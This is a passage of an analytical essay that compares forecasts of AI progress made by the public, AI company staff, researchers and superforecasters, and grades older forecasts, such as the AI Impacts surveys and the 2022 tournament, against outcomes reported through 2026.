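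Of the Swedes who replied, 82.6% expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs, mostly within six to ten years. Only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people, and the typical date was more than 20 years away. In AI Impacts' surveys from 2023 and 2024, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a similar standard by a date in the 2040s. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large majority of the Swedes did not expect AI to reach a level that the typical researcher thought more likely than not within a few decades.

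More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job. Many respondents were probably not thinking about ability systematically, although a machine could escape control without being able to do every job. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents by their other answers and placed 42% in one group. Its members were worried about AI because they expected so much of it, and most expected medical breakthroughs along with mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable machines.

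Americans have a similar mix of hopes and fears. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports on a YouGov survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025. In the survey, 48% named curing serious diseases among their three greatest hopes for AI, and 64% worried that it would lead to job losses. Both the hope and the fear depend on AI being good at difficult work.

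### Why the groups expect different things

The surveys allow at least a rough test of five explanations for why experts and the public expect different abilities from AI: access to unreleased models, how often people use AI, self-selection, financial interest, and different beliefs about how fast AI improves.

Anthropic's employees often try models before the public can and have larger budgets for using them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report. TecnoAndroid argues that if the employees expected more mainly because they had seen stronger models, they should also have rated present AI more highly, but about a quarter of each group thought AI could already run a scientific study. Superforecasters' answers are further evidence against this explanation. Few superforecasters are likely to have special access, yet they expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks two years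 earlier than the experts did.

The two groups may know different things about the present even though their answers were similar. Some members of the public may have guessed, and staff may have answered only about models on sale. Access could also affect what staff expect of the future. The median staff member estimated that AI already does 51% of the work of building a leading model, and would do 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% by 2030. Someone who believes that AI is helping to build its successor has a reason to expect faster progress, even if they rate the present model no higher than outsiders do.

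Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic staff. Regular users were about two-fifths of the way from people who had never used AI to the staff. Occupation explains little of the remaining gap. Americans who work in computing, engineering and science thought AI could do 33% of their work by 2030. The regular users among them estimated 40%, while Anthropic staff estimated 75%.

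"Regular use" may mean very different things inside and outside Anthropic, however. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that the same employees produced more after adopting new AI tools. Few Americans who use a chatbot at work have seen anything like this.

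The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* reports another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 people who use Claude. Those who delegated more work to it also expected it to take over more of their work in the next year. Experience with Claude may have raised their expectations, or people with high expectations may delegate more. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs within five years, but a single session with a 2023 model is weak evidence about the effect of working with agents for months.

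Self-selection may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the American public, because people who expect AI to progress slowly have less reason to join a company that builds it. Indirect evidence comes from visitors to Anthropic's website, where the company published a short version of the questions on September 9. In the first 48 hours, 23,075 visitors from 146 countries answered them. Their answers implied economic growth of 12.5% in 2030, about 60% of the way from the public's 5.4% to the staff's 17.1%. Most of these visitors presumably neither worked at Anthropic nor had seen its unreleased models, but they were interested enough in AI to visit the site. People interested in AI can therefore have expectations much closer to the staff's. Self-selection does not necessarily account for 60% of the gap, because the visitors probably also used AI more than most people, and the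 growth figure depends on beliefs about how widely AI will be adopted as well as how capable it will be.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that panel members from the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not consistently expect more or less AI progress than those who had not.

Employees of AI companies may persuade themselves that their product will transform the world, especially if their own wealth depends on it. The heads of the leading AI companies, who have the most to gain, predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of LEAP's experts did. But LEAP's industry experts did not differ consistently from its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters, who earn nothing from high expectations, also expected more progress than the public on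 some questions. Financial interest may have added to the extreme optimism of Anthropic's staff, but it cannot be the main reason why experts in general expect more than the public.

The staff were also probably not just advertising. Most of them expected US unemployment, now 4.2%, to exceed 12% by 2030, while most American workers expected no more than about 8%. A company that wanted to reassure customers and governments would be unlikely to choose that forecast. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was about equally strong in both groups. Staff and the public seem to reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different beliefs about AI.

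The explanation that best fits the surveys is that the groups expect AI to improve at different rates. In Anthropic's survey, staff and US adults agreed about present AI but disagreed about 2027 and 2030. LEAP's groups agreed about the end of 2026 but disagreed about the 2030s. The US adults who thought that AI would never manage some of the tasks expected progress to stop before AI could do them, but at most 2% of staff thought this about any task.

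However, the comparison mostly shows where the groups disagree, not why. Frequent use of AI explains part of the disagreement, or is at least correlated with it. Explaining the rest would require separating what people learn at AI companies from what they believed before joining. Anthropic could ask new employees the same questions in the week they accept the job and again a year later, and ask former employees after they lose access to its models. If expectations rose sharply only after people joined, self-selection could not explain the rise, though owning shares in the company still might.

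### A different gap from that of the 1960s

In the early computer age, the public often expected more of machines than their builders did. When Robert Lee's interviewers questioned Americans in 1963, many said that computers could already think. The builders correctly believed that they could not. But some leading researchers were very bold about the future. Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Nobody asked ordinary people to predict a date.

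Researchers such as Simon also expected rapid progress, as Anthropic's staff do now, so the gap between experts and the public has not simply reversed. The larger change is that the public no longer seems to overestimate existing machines compared with the people who build them. Millions of people now use AI and can see some of what it does well or badly. But they learn little from today's model about how good the next one will be, unless they remember how much worse the last one was.

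## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's staff or the American public has the better forecast for 2030, but the target dates of some older forecasts have passed. Most of these forecasts are about single tasks or test scores, because those are the easiest to put a date on and check.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a researcher gives machines a 50% chance of folding laundry by 2021. If no machine can do it by then, he may still have been right, because he gave failure the same chance. But if he makes such forecasts for many tasks, machines should manage about half of the tasks by the dates he gave. If they manage nearly all of them by then, he underestimated how fast AI would progress.

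Checking forecasts before all their dates have passed can make forecasters look too pessimistic about progress. A predicted date is known to be too late as soon as a machine does the task before then, but nobody can know that a date was too early until it has passed. The outcomes are also not independent. One new model may do five of the tasks at once, so five forecasts that were too late may reflect a single unexpected advance.

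The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters can predict a benchmark result by giving a range that they are 90% sure will contain it. Over many questions, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain the result. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for such ranges, for example on how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and so spread out that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them.

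### The 2016 survey of researchers

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, from winning at poker to writing a bestselling novel. The writer Scott Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six tasks that AI had done earlier than expected and six that were late, and concluded that the researchers had shown no consistent bias.

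The dates Alexander prints give a slightly different count. AI had done six tasks before the year of the 50% date, two during that year and three after it. Another five were overdue, including folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. That makes six early and eight late. Alexander's conclusion still holds, since 14 tosses of a fair coin give six heads or fewer about 40% of the time.

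Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, calculated a Brier score, on which lower is better, for the researchers' forecasts in the same survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about nine. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come one and a half times sooner. They were therefore about right on the overall speed.

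The researchers knew less about which tasks AI would manage first. A forecaster who knew only that AI would manage 10 of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost as well as the researchers. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. His method rounded many of their probabilities down, so their true score was probably a little better.

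#### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group in the summer of 2022. By the time Alexander graded their answers a year later, AI had done nine tasks before the 50% date and none after it. None of the forecasts could yet have proved too early, because the earliest of the new dates was 2024.

The better evidence against the 2022 group is that the researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If their probabilities had been accurate, no more than about three of the 32 tasks would have happened that early. Some had already happened before the survey. A program beat poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT did five more of the tasks three months after the survey ended, and the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

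Alexander suspects that many respondents named a wait that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later, half of the six years that had passed. An answer of "about seven years" may look accurate if given in 2016 but badly wrong if given again in 2022. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers' good record was partly luck.

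#### The 2016 dates at the end of 2026

The 50% date has now arrived for 28 of the 32 tasks. The five tasks that were overdue in 2023 will count as late no matter when a machine does them. In 2016, researchers did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066, but it did so in 2026. A system that can do that could almost certainly also match the best students in the Putnam competition, which they had expected in 2051. That brings the count to eight tasks early and eight late.

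The count leaves out two tasks whose forecast dates are still to come and twelve that would need a fresh judgment, such as assembling any Lego set or composing a song that sounds like Taylor Swift. It also treats all errors alike, though AI sorted numbers and answered factual questions only a year later than forecast and proved theorems 40 years earlier than forecast.

### The tournament of 2022

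From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

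Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the participants. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those.

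The AI questions went differently. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

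Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On the Olympiad question, the specialists thought success nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet the two groups' Brier scores were similar, at about 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Any forecast that is confident in the wrong direction scores badly, and the degree of confidence makes little difference. This is one way two groups can tie overall even though one anticipated AI progress noticeably better.

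The four outcomes all depended on progress in language models, so the four forecasting errors are more like one large error than four independent ones. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost about half as much in 2024 as it did, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

### Forecasts made since 2024

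In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with results. Some of his figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026; median expert: 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
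| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal steps. When scores are low, doubling from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as doubling from 10% to 20%, but he would have equated it with a rise from 10% to 12%.

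He concludes that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The tournament supports part of this ranking, since superforecasters expected less of AI than specialists. But the order depends on the question: in the panel's spring survey, superforecasters gave the highest forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of the year, though only by a few minutes.

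The claim that almost everyone expected too little progress also has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who forecast 2025 results around the start of that year. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were very close on a test of machine learning research, too low on computer use and much too low on cybersecurity. For cybersecurity they expected 62%, and the best system reached 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they expected 88% and the result was 81%.

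Half of these people thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030, much earlier than the typical researcher did. Within the group, those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so early timelines don't seem to explain the group's success.

#### Company leaders

Todd's rule for reading the leaders' forecasts is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. An error of a year is small compared with that of a survey that is off by decades, but it might matter to a company that hired or fired people based on a six-month forecast.

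AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about AI writing 90% of code. The site is meant to record the loudest predictions, so one success in five is little evidence of how accurate ordinary ones are.

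A larger forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI arguably does so in mathematics now, but only about a quarter of Anthropic's own staff thought in August 2026 that AI could already run a scientific study, so the forecast as a whole looks too early. It may still prove closer than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that nearly all of those fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

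### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest known errors about mathematics.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | What AI would do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 50% by 2066 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | The same | 50% by 2037 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median) |
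| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | Solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, 28 years before the researchers' median date. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that it can. Its example is a vortex that shrinks and speeds up, with its velocity growing without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at a time, and it found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents to it when a related problem was solved,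 and passed useful ideas between groups.

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by himself and Claude on November 20, and that Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Alpöge chose the approach, and he says Claude then went far beyond him.

A median date doesn't show how likely the researchers thought such an early success was. If a problem has the same chance of being solved each year and a 50% chance of being solved within 30 years, it has about a 4% chance of being solved within 21 months, the time the first solution took. One such miss could be bad luck, but the forecasts of 2016 and 2022 erred in the same direction, so bad luck is a poor explanation for all three.

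#### What the forecasters had argued

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes panelists' reasons for their forecasts. Those who gave low chances pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. They thought the rest needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce, and that Olympiad questions were a different kind of challenge because bright teenagers can solve them in an afternoon with known techniques. Those who gave high chances answered that mathematics has clear rules and that a computer can check the results. They also cited DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, might finish one of the seven in 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant the Navier-Stokes problem. He was nearly right about the date, but the company was not DeepMind.

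Superforecasters, experts and the public gave much the same answers on this question, so relying on one group over another would not have made a forecast much better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called it pure fantasy.

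Expectations lagged behind progress on the Riemann hypothesis until the last weeks before its proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 10, 2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Both statements may well have been true at the time, but they were a poor guide to the next four months. Thezvi's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* includes a comment by the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 one week before it came out.

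#### Solving a problem and winning the prize

Some of the low forecasts may turn out right only because of the prize's waiting period. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it awards one. Some LEAP panelists thought this wait alone made a 2027 award almost impossible. The institute has not decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era," according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

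Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Only 17 people had given forecasts when the median was December 2035. Someone who expected AI to find a proof in 2030, but expected peer review to be slow, could reasonably have given a later date, so this forecast may have been less wrong about AI than it looks.

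### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario included many numerical predictions, which its writers could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on these measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, progress that the scenario expected in a year would take about 18 months. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

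In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value rose to $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

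The overall score depends on how the graders combine the measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories. When they averaged over individual predictions, they got 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The result for METR's time horizon depends on the baseline. Progress was 66% as fast as on the graph they published in 2025, but they had drawn that graph incorrectly. It was 104% as fast as a central run of their model implied.

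If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they estimate that it will take place between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, but Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Because events can run late by much more than they can run early, such a scenario is more likely to be too fast than too slow. Progress at three-quarters of the predicted speed is also a smaller error than the panel's on FrontierMath, where AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 by September 2026.

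### Sales, jobs and growth

Forecasts of economic effects have a different record, which varies by effect. People have underestimated how much customers would spend on AI. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's report, who had unusually high expectations of AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that they would still have forecast at most $19 billion with the correct one. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

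Forecasts of large effects on jobs have done poorly. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade after Hinton advised people to stop training them. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effect on employment or total output by now, and he finds none. Forecasters could therefore be right about the economy while greatly underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Test scores depend only on what a model can do, but whether a hospital employs fewer radiologists also depends on its managers, its patients and the law. Revenue also depends on more than a model's abilities, but less so than employment, because a firm can buy AI services long before it reorganizes work around them. Revenue of $100 billion a year is very large for two young companies but only about a third of one percent of US output.

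Most longer-term economic forecasts cannot be checked yet. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarizes a 2026 study in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast economic growth. Even with rapid AI progress, only the specialists from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. Nobody can check these forecasts before 2030. Jobs have changed little so far, but this is weak evidence because the strongest models are only months old.

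### Overpromised or underestimated

People who have followed AI for a long time often conclude that its promoters always promise too much, while those who have followed it only since 2022 tend to conclude that forecasters expect too little. Both groups have good evidence, but it comes from different forecasts.

The famous failed forecasts from before 1973 were mostly promises by enthusiasts, and later writers remembered them because they failed. Many concerned general intelligence or any work a person can do. The recent underestimates concern language, programming and mathematics, and come mostly from surveys and panels. They are better evidence of typical expectations because the organizers recorded everyone's answer before the result. The underestimates don't extend to every task, since even in 2016 researchers expected too much of AI at laundry and Angry Birds.

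The accuracy of researchers' forecasts has varied by period as well as by subject. Researchers forecasting in 2016 were about right on the overall speed of progress over the next six years, but a mostly new group in 2022 badly underestimated it over the following year. Anyone who trusted researchers' dates because of the first result would have been wrong almost immediately. Assuming that their dates are too late could also prove wrong if progress slows.

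No one yet knows which lesson applies to the dates forecast for HLMI or AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants whose near-term forecasts were more accurate did not hold systematically different views of long-term risks, including those from AI. The next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.
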